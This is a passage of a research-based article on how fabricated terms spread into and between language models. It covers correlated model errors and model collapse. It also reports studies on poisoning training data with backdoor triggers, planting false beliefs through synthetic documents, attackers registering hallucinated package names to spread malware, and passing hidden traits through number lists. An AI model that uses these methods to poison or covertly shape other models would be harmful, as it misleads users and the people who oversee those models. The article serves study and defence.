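| Bixonimania, up to the end of 2024 | 5 (two blog posts, two preprints, one article) | No test of training alone |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy", April 2025 | 22 papers, plus the misread scans | GPT-3 and later models complete the old passage |
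| Trivia facts | About 10 | BLOOM answers about 25% correctly |
| Trivia facts | About 10,000 | BLOOM answers more than 55% correctly |
| Trigger for gibberish | 100 | No effect observed |
| Trigger for gibberish | 250 | Works at every model size tested |
| Vaccine misinformation | 2,000 | Harmful output rises by 4.8% |

If a corpus like peS2o includes between a third and a half of published papers, it will contain about 7 to 11 of the 22. Dolma 3 draws on a wider range of sources, but even if it included all 22 as both PDFs and web pages, that would be only 44 documents. If each web page also got the maximum weight of seven, the model would encounter the term in about 176 documents, counting repeats (22 × 7 + 22). That is between the number of documents that failed to establish a trigger and the number that succeeded. The real figure is almost certainly much lower, since it is very unlikely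 that every paper was included twice or that every page scored in the top few per cent.

On these numbers, a term found in a couple of dozen papers will usually reach a corpus, but it is probably too rare for models to start using it unprompted. This judgement is rough because papers differ from the planted documents in some ways that would make models more likely to retain a term and in others that would make them less likely to.

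The model in the experiment learned to produce gibberish after one trigger string, which didn't require it to treat anything as true or use a term correctly in a new sentence. Each planted document was also built around the trigger, whereas a paper on cellulose mentions its microscopy only once. Both differences suggest that a model needs more documents to learn a fabricated term than to learn a trigger.

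Competition from correct text matters even more. The trigger presumably never appeared in the clean text, so no amount of clean text could teach the model a different response to it. But "vegetative electron microscopy" competes with "scanning electron microscopy". Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains the false phrase 20 times and the correct one 200,000 times. A model that reproduces these frequencies would write "vegetative" about once for every 10,000 times it writes "scanning". Two infini-gram searches could provide the real counts.

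"Bixonimania" filled a data void, so there was no such competing text until the hoax became known. Similarly, when GPT-3 is prompted with the preceding lines of the page from the 1959 article, hardly any other text continues them, so a few copies of the bad scan may have been enough for it to learn the error. The number of documents a model needs therefore depends on the prompt.

Tortured phrases are far more numerous. The Problematic Paper Screener lists over 26,000 papers, and if a corpus like peS2o included one in three, it would contain more than 8,000 of them. The most popular phrases may well appear in more than 250 of those, but almost all of them have an established equivalent that is vastly more common. Invented references have few established alternatives, but each one is rare, and even "Education governance and datafication" appears in at least 30 versions.

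Copying on the web can increase the number of times an error appears in training data. Gracia also searched two large collections of web text for errors in EU laws that the EU had officially corrected in French or Italian, and for errors in Internet standards. The searches found at least 124 of 1,764 faulty legal passages, 113 of them on sites that did not belong to the EU. For the Internet standards, 60 of 2,321 known errors appeared in pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported, and the corrected text appeared in a later page for only two of the 60. These are minimum counts because the searches covered only part of the web. However, people have more reason to copy a law than the methods section of a paper on ibuprofen.

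### When the correction is the rare text

Training on a corpus with many errors may not make a model more likely to prefer them. In a collection of EU legislation used to train legal models, Gracia found that 1,989 of 2,082 corrected passages (95.5%) were still in their faulty form. Gracia expected a model trained on that collection to favour the faulty versions more often than the general model it was based on, but it preferred them in 53.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference that could easily be chance.

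Five other models each answered 59 questions about serious errors of this kind without access to documents. Of the 295 answers, 127 clearly favored either the faulty or the corrected version, and 57 of those (45%) favored the faulty one, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Only one of the 295 answers stated that the model did not know. The simplest explanation is that the models had learned neither version well and were mostly guessing, though there were no questions about uncorrected passages for comparison.

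Corrections, like errors, may appear too rarely in training data for a model to retain them. A retraction notice is usually one short page, while the paper it concerns may have many readers and citations. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers were that the article had not been retracted.

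The models identified some retractions correctly, and they wrongly reported a retraction for only 28 of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. Their correct identifications must therefore mostly reflect something they had learned, even if the reasons they gave were often wrong. But Thelwall chose high-profile cases, which journalists and other researchers had presumably written about. A model is even less likely to know about a correction to an obscure paper that nobody discussed.

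By this reasoning, models may now be less likely to learn "vegetative electron microscopy" as a real term than most other fabricated terms. In newer corpora, the articles from 2025 that call it nonsense could outnumber the papers that use it in earnest. False terms that nobody has noticed have no such articles to correct them.

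## Why separate models invent the same names

Two models can also invent the same term when neither saw it in training. An invented term is still a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers train their models on much the same text, so a wrong answer that is likely in one model is often likely in another.

Many Python packages have names that combine "py" with what they handle. If a programmer asks for a package that reads an obscure file format, a model that doesn't know the right one may well put "py" in front of the format's name. A second model may well do the same, even if neither has seen that name before.

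A model's most likely answer can be one that is uncommon in its training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that current models, given little direction, write stories with a narrow range of names, places and jobs, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The name is uncommon in books and on the web. The later stages of Olmo 3's training included 78,958 stories, but only about 3,053 contained any of the 11 unusual words that the researchers traced. These stories made up less than one in a million of its training documents, yet they strongly influenced what it wrote. Models may therefore share defaults because their developers use similar methods after the first stage of training, not only because their training data overlaps.

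### Invented software packages

The best measurements come from programming, where people install ready-made software, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A name is either in a registry or not, so researchers can check millions of names automatically, which nobody can do for the names of diseases or laboratory methods.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave coding tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages the code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were not in package registries, and 205,474 of those were different names.

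To test whether a model repeats invented names, researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Presumably the persistent names were much more probable than any alternative, while the others were among many candidates of similar probability.

Different models agreed much less often. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models. But this percentage counts each name once, no matter how often it appeared, so it understates how often a programmer would encounter a shared name.

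In a replication with newer models, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and got 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names were invented. All five models invented the same 104 names. These made up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

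On average, a pair of models shared about 22% of the names that either one invented. The highest overlap was 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Churilov could not tell whether those two had learned from the same sources or had developed the same naming habits separately.

Churilov suggests that models share names partly because tutorials and forum posts refer to packages by informal names, and partly because models extend naming conventions too far. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a registered name. Deleted packages explain very little, since Spracklen and colleagues found that only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names had belonged to packages that once existed.

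Results for the programming language Rust also suggest that the names models invent in common come mostly from particular confusions. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found that some invented package names were real components of Rust's own libraries, such as "thread", that a model had mistaken for separate packages. Of these names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names.

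The first percentage may be too high. Five of the ten most frequent "inventions" in the study are real Rust components with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet. The extraction program seems to have misread the tab character, which programmers write as "\t". This error would affect every model's output in the same way and make the models look more alike than they are.

Unlike an invented disease, an invented package can become real, because anyone can register its name. Attackers can register such names to distribute malware to programmers who trust a model's suggestion. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

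### Questions about invented concepts

Package names are short and follow conventions, so some overlap is unsurprising. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also agree about concepts that one of them made up. They had 13 models from four families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about nonexistent concepts in 17 subjects, and mark one of the four options as correct. Other models then had to answer the questions, although no real answers existed. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith".

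The models chose the marked option in 54% of the questions they answered, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In a second version, the question writer first wrote a paragraph explaining its concept and then wrote a question about it. The rate rose to 86%, even though the answering models saw only the question.

Some of this is ordinary test-taking. In the second version, most of the question writers made the marked option the longest one in more than half of their questions. But a model that always chose the longest option would score well below 86%. Three researchers who tried 340 of the questions also did much worse than the models, so the models evidently detected something the researchers missed.

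Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training corpus. They note that models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance on the invented multiple-choice questions, while newer models with 7 or 8 billion did well even without the training that turns a model into a chatbot. But models of the older generation were often bad at real multiple-choice exams too, so their scores may be weak evidence of what they had learned to imagine.

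The test also supplied the options, so it shows that models treat the same invention as plausible when it appears in a list, which is easier than producing it unprompted. This result is most relevant once a fabricated term has appeared, because a second model asked to check the first one's text may treat the term as plausible for the same reasons that the first one produced it.

### When two models are wrong together

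Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement on real exam questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
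| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement has causes other than shared training. The chance levels are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting, which is rarely true of an exam. Students who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same option. And where the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

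However, agreement was far from complete. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that confident errors recur across companies more often than chance predicts.

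The effect on checking is easy to calculate. Suppose two models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 5%:

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
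| They disagree | 18% | 10% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. A user who accepts only answers they agree on would be wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors were independent, but 5.6% of the time if half of each model's errors were shared. The models would also disagree less often in the second case, which could easily make the user trust them more.

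Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, the probability that both err is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example where half of the errors are shared, ρ is about 0.44.

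Choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing an unrelated one, although the usual advice is to take it from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested that advice with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. At error rates of 10%, the formula also predicts a small drop, from 4.2% to 3.3%.

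When the tests used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The tests paired each false claim with a true one, so the percentage would be lower where false claims are rarer.

### Repeated references and authors

Agreement between models is much better evidence that an answer is real when the answer is a reference. Naser compared the titles that ten models gave to the same prompts. Only 16.5% of the titles given by just one model matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Two invented titles can differ at any of several words, while a well-known real title has only one correct form.

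The percentages show that a title exists, but not that the rest of the reference is right. Naser's score gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a reference passes at 80, so a real title with the right year and entirely false authors would pass.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) also found little overlap between inventions. Its tests included 50 passages for which a published paper had given a fabricated reference. When the models fabricated a reference for one of these passages, it generally differed from the published one. The average similarity between the two titles was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the models had not learned the published fabrications in training.

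These results are compatible with the dozens of citations of "Education governance and datafication" because so many people use chatbots. Suppose a model produces a certain false title in one of every 10,000 requests on a subject. Two particular users would both get it only once in 100 million pairs of requests, yet 400,000 requests would produce it about 40 times. Investigators would notice this title because it recurs and never hear of the thousands that appeared once, so a count of 40 is weak evidence of copying.

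Invented people recur far more often than titles. In tests by Brzozowski and Chung, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named its fictional expert Aris Thorne in 93% of replies. When they asked for two people, it paired him with Lena Petrova 37% of the time. Even two matching names, like the repeated co-authors in İlter's audit, therefore prove little.

The most frequent names in these tests differed between companies' models, but some parts of the names were the same. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists "Kaelen Voss" among the most common characters from a Gemini model and "Elian Voss" among those from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, although the test setting was meant to reduce repetition. OpenAI's models tend to use "Elara Voss".

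The favourites also change over time. The 66% rate for Elena Vasquez came from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but the rate in Sonnet 4.6 was 6%. To judge whether a repeated name points to copying, an investigator would have to test the models available when the papers were written.

An October 2024 paper that Brzozowski and Chung found on the research network ResearchGate lists both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as authors. These names are the defaults of two different companies' models, so a single request is unlikely to have produced both. Somebody may have combined the output of several models or taken one of the names from an earlier document.

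## What happens when models train on text written by models

A model can pick up an invented name from another model by training on its output. Developers often train models on such output unintentionally, because the web pages they collect include many written with chatbots. They also do it deliberately, through synthetic data and distillation. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training, such as answers to a long list of questions. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the answers of a usually larger teacher model, or the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word.

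A web page can contain any false term that a chatbot or its user put there. When developers generate synthetic data or distill a model, they choose the questions, and a model answering questions about algebra has no reason to mention vegetative electron microscopy.

### How much text is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They ran detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages from crawls since January 2019. They corrected for the detectors' errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when people must have written nearly all pages themselves. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year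 in the previous two years.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found only 10% in July 2026, although it used the same archive and one of the same detectors. Pew looked only at English pages, which makes the gap more puzzling, because Visokay and colleagues found more machine-written text in English than in other languages. The choice of pages probably accounts for some of the gap. Search Engine Journal points out that Pew scored every page it collected, including forums and homepages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They also allowed for machine-written pages that the detectors had missed, while Pew reported the share that its detector flagged.

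The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore greatly understates the uncertainty. Hardly any web pages can have been machine-written in 2019, yet even the corrected estimates for that year range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site is, so the 2026 figure may also be a few percentage points too high.

Machine-written text makes up a larger share of new pages than of a whole crawl, which also includes pages older than ChatGPT. In the Pew Research Center's sample, over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine writing. But only 10–15% of pages give a date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports that Graphite, a search marketing firm, classed about half of new English-language articles as mainly machine-written, and that this share has hardly changed since early 2025.

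None of this gives the share of machine-written text in a training corpus, because developers discard most of what they collect. Machine-written text is most common on poorly connected sites, at 27.5% of pages, and least common on the most central ones, at 11.6%, so a developer who favours well-known sites would get less of it. But the quality classifier for Dolma 3 was trained partly on conversations with chatbots as examples of good text, so it may well give machine-written pages high scores.

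The estimates for scientific papers are higher still. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched almost 1.2 million articles in PubMed Central for 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT. The method is easiest to follow with a single word. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", but the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted only 33%. If q is the actual share, p the predicted share and β the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, then

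β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Dividing by 1 − p accounts for abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, where the word is no evidence of whether a model was involved. The use of this word alone therefore implies that models were involved in at least a quarter of abstracts. Searching for many words at once gives a higher minimum, which for full papers reached 89% in December 2025, up from 52% for all of 2024.

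The 89% is the share of papers in which at least one passage shows signs of a model. Among passages of about 255 words, the share was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections, where one would expect a laboratory technique to be named. Much of this is presumably language editing, since the 2025 estimate was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK. The method also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but some authors may have picked up new words from reading chatbot text.

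Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, had estimated that more than 10% of papers from 2024 contained LLM-assisted text. That is compatible with 52%, because Gray's method gives only a minimum. All these figures measure who or what wrote the text, not how much of it is false. Most machine-written pages surely contain no fabricated terms.

### A bell curve that narrows

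When each model trains on the output of the one before, the models can lose variety and accuracy over the generations. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse and published the best-known account of it in 2024. Their simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. A program draws n numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats both steps with each new curve, never going back to the original numbers.

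If the program takes the average squared distance from the sample's own mean as its estimate of the variance, the expected variance after t rounds is

E[σₜ²] = σ₀² (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

Each round loses a fraction 1/n of the variance because the sampled numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so their spread is underestimated. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Rare values far from the centre disappear first.

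Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run. Both results hold because random gains and losses multiply. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of where it started. The variance declines in a typical run, but a few runs in which it becomes very large keep the average constant.

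Suresh and colleagues also found that collapse takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. With millions of samples per round, it would take millions of rounds, so the bell curve explains how collapse happens but is of little use for predicting how soon. It also leaves out errors that real models add. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, or may learn it imperfectly.

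Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss in words. Le trained a very simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model trained on the same amount of text, taken partly or wholly from the previous model's output. After 12 generations, the training text still contained these shares of the rare words that it had started with:

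| Training text in each generation | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh text from the book | 49% |
| 30% fresh text | 75% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% |
| All text from every earlier generation | 100% |
| Only model output, filtered for likeness to a reference sample of the book | 2% |

By the twelfth generation without fresh text, the model was producing strings like "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". Le could predict the share of rare words in the first four rows almost exactly from chance sampling alone, so a bias against rare words isn't needed to explain their loss.

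OPT-125m, a small modern language model, kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations of training on its own output, compared with the 33% expected from sampling alone. Each generation started again from the original model, which had already learned many rare words elsewhere. Le suggests that this is why the model kept so many of them.

*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's answers can become less accurate while its prose still reads well, which makes them "confidently wrong". Training on model output may therefore create new falsehoods while old ones disappear.

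### What happens if developers keep the original text

In the worst cases of collapse, each generation's text replaces all earlier training data. Developers have no reason to work this way, since human-written text is still available when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models of several kinds and sizes moved towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the original data, but avoided it when the output was added to that data.

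Their mathematical example, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous one produced, shows why. By generation i, the newest batch is only 1/i of all the data, and the extra error it contributes is proportional to 1/i². The total error is therefore the first model's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. With replacement, every generation adds a full unit. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result by proving that, when data are replaced in this setting, the error grows without limit in practically every run and not just on average.

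*Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, seems to contradict this, since it finds collapse even when synthetic data make up a small part of the total. The disagreement is largely about what "collapse" means. Suppose 1% of the records used to calculate an average height overstate height by 10 centimetres. The average will be 0.1 centimetres too high whether there are a thousand records or a billion. In the same way, a constant share of faulty synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. The model's error stays bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, but never falls to zero. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions of collapse in the literature.

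*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) examines what happens as the share of human text shrinks. It analyses a bell curve fitted to a growing pile of real and generated numbers, and finds that the error in the estimated mean at most doubles. For example, if the pile starts with 20 real numbers and grows by 10 generated ones each round, the error rises to 1.74 times its initial value and never falls. If even a small constant share of each new batch is real, the error eventually falls.

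*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* concludes, more pessimistically, that mixing real data into each generation's training set fails in the long run if developers gradually reduce the share of real data. The two results probably differ because the first method keeps all earlier data, while the second apparently mixes a new training set for each generation.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to commercial models. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) calls the experimental evidence on language models "fragmented" because researchers use different measures and set-ups. Most studies also train a model on its own output, whereas in practice many companies' models train on one another's text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that there has been little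 research on the long-term effects of this.

### Why a rare falsehood should disappear

Model collapse works against the spread of fabricated terms, though people often mention the two together. Collapse removes rare content, including fabricated terms.

Suppose that a developer builds a corpus of M words entirely from the output of a model that reproduces the frequencies of its own training text. If a term makes up a share p of that text, one expects it to appear k = Mp times in the new corpus. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that it does not appear at all:

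(1 − p)ᴹ ≈ e⁻ᵏ

For k = 1 this is 37%, and for k = 10 it is less than 0.01%. The expected frequency stays the same from one corpus to the next, since in some runs the term appears more often than before. But once it has failed to appear, later models cannot learn it from the corpus, so the risk builds up. The last column of this table follows from a formula that Suresh and colleagues derived for a similar kind of sampling:

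| Times the term appears now | Absent from the next corpus | Gone after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 30 | Practically never | 0.6% |

A term that appears ten times is almost certain to survive one round of resampling, but has a nearly one in five chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Actual losses would probably be greater, because people often run models with settings that favour likely words.

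A fabricated term therefore needs something to counteract sampling if it is to persist. Authors may copy it into new papers, or developers may repeat the page it is on in the training data. Dolma 3 repeats the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. Appearing seven times instead of once reduces a term's chance of being absent from the next corpus from 37% to 0.09%. A term that models keep inventing can reappear even after it drops out of the corpus.

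Riis uses "selection" for everything that determines which text becomes and stays public, such as editing, search rankings and fact-checking. Without selection, the corpus drifts at random. Editors and developers who select for correctness remove false terms faster than chance would, but those who select for fluent writing may favour a false term in a well-written article over a true one in a badly written article.

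The filter in Le's experiment favored text that resembled ordinary text. It left only 2% of the rare words, far fewer than random sampling did, and it would presumably delete the name of a real but rare disease as readily as an invented one. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proposes a different filter, which keeps only the outputs in which the model has high confidence. This may prevent collapse, but a falsehood the model has learned well would pass the filter.

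The best remedy for collapse also preserves fabricated terms. If developers keep all the original text, they keep the original mistakes along with it. Le's model of copying makes this precise. Let a be the chance that fresh or original text alone supplies a given term to a new corpus, and c the chance that model output passes the term on if the previous corpus had it. In the long run, the chance that a corpus contains the term is

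a / (1 − (1 − a)c)

With a = 0.4 and c = 0.8, this comes to 77%. With a = 0, it is zero for any c below 1, so imperfect copying by models can't sustain a term by itself. But about twenty papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy" are on publishers' websites, and each crawl can collect them again. As long as those papers stay online uncorrected, the term can persist even if no model ever repeats it.

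Le also trained models on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations, and compared models trained from scratch with models that continued training from the previous generation. The continued models retained more of the unchanged facts but also gave more outdated answers. A fabricated term that journals have corrected is much like an outdated fact, so a developer who updates an existing model is more likely to carry the term over than one who trains a new model.

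### Synthetic data made from questions

Even a model that has firmly learned a falsehood will rarely put it into synthetic data. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models on planted material, such as text meant to make them praise a particular politician. The models behaved as intended when asked about the subject, but when they answered questions from ordinary training sets, the planted content appeared in less than 0.1% of the answers.

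The reason is that very few questions were about the planted subjects. In four comparisons between planted subjects and public question sets, between 0.00% and 0.24% of the questions touched on the subject. Planting more material would not have helped, because it would not have changed how many questions touched on the subject.

This is reassuring for most invented terms, which are far more obscure than a well-known politician. But a developer who wanted a medical model might ask thousands of questions about eyelid complaints, giving bixonimania many more chances to come up. The result also covers only synthetic data made up of answers to questions. A model asked to rewrite existing papers in clearer language might keep a false term that was already in the text.

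### Documents that assert a false fact

Models learn a specific falsehood from other models' text if there is enough of it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have one model write thousands of varied documents that treat a false claim as true, then continue training another model on them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) lists five such claims, including one that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they had rejected, and others about Roman concrete and how to bake a cake. The standard training set was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers measured belief partly by having another model judge whether the trained model's answers agreed more with the false claim or the true one.

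That makes 20 million tokens about a single claim. The method shows that a model can learn a falsehood from text that no human wrote, but it doesn't show what happens with the far smaller amounts found in the scientific literature.

Models can learn a false fact from these documents even when the text looks synthetic. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers asked models to rate how realistic such documents were, and the original model recognised most of them as highly synthetic. After training on them, models gave higher ratings to documents about their own implanted fact, and sometimes rated them as more realistic than real web pages. A developer who used such a model to choose text for the next corpus might therefore let the falsehood through.

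Training on many false facts can also make a model more credulous in general. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single round of fine-tuning that makes a model treat a new false statement in its prompt somewhat as if it had learned it in training. The researchers intended this effect, and on some tests it was weaker than when they trained the model on each fact separately.

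### What a student learns from its teacher

In distillation, whether a student copies a particular error depends on a technical choice. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list of eight items after the seventh, a mistake their students almost never made. The teachers made it in about 20% of their answers.

In the simplest form of distillation, the student trains on the teacher's answers. Students trained this way made the error about as often as their teachers. In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. The developer can measure the gap between the two models' probabilities with either forward or reverse KL. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL, which several recent training recipes use, had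 raised it by less than 0.05 points.

Let q be the teacher's probability of making the error and p the student's. Leaving aside the learning rate, the student's log-odds of making it change at about these speeds:

forward KL: 2(q − p)

reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

where logit x is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). The extra factor p means that a student hardly learns to do what it hardly ever does. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the two speeds are about 0.4 and 0.008, a fiftyfold difference. The formula correctly predicts which method passes on the error, though not how quickly. In longer runs with reverse KL, three of eight students in one model family eventually acquired it.

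Another of Li and colleagues' tests is more informative about invented terms. They had a teacher model replace a real identification code with a wrong ten-token code. A student trained with forward KL learned to depart from the real code but did not learn the teacher's wrong one. A student trained with reverse KL learned neither. If the same is true of disease names, a student may learn from its teacher to invent a disease without learning the name its teacher invented.

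*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found much the same with arbitrary facts. The facts were tables of random digits, which a model can only memorise, since no rule connects the entries. Students trained with reverse KL correctly answered an average of 13% of questions about tables that only the teacher had learned. They scored 79% on a new skill, which was combining tables they already knew in unfamiliar ways. Forward KL passed on many more of the facts. An invented name such as "neurocadmiumatosis" is also an arbitrary fact, because a student cannot work it out from anything else it knows.

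A student model trained on a teacher model's output can inherit long strings of words from it. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained translation models only on a teacher's output. These students reproduced 3.4% more of the teacher's original training examples word for word than models of the same size trained directly on those examples. They were also 57% more likely to complete a memorised translation from part of the sentence, and they hallucinated more. A badly scanned sentence could therefore pass from teacher to student if the developer's prompts led the teacher to reproduce it.

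Student models can also inherit a teacher's way of answering. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students inherit overconfidence and then make false statements on subjects where they lack the facts. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), medical models gave better final answers after distillation, but their reasoning steps contained more factual errors. Inheriting such tendencies could lead students to fabricate more terms, even if they don't copy any particular term from the teacher.

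### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student model can even acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

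In the original experiments, this worked only if teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's preference for cats slightly shifts which numbers it chooses, in a way that depends on the base model rather than on what the numbers mean. Training on those numbers gives a student from the same base model the same preference, but for any other student the shift is just noise. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the effect.

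*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) qualifies the condition. It compared students trained on numbers generated by a biased teacher with control students. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students beat every control, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting values and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of the students beat every control, and the probability typically rose by 0.8 points. The effect also crossed weakly between model families.

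*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that an ability can pass between copies of the same base model, but found no transfer between different base models. Its teacher model counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached about 44%, compared with about 27% for the base model. In a second version, with a new teacher and training limited to one part of each model, the student reached 59.8%. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preferences can also pass between different models when the training uses broader sets of ordinary questions. In those cases, the student may be picking up hints from the meaning of the text.

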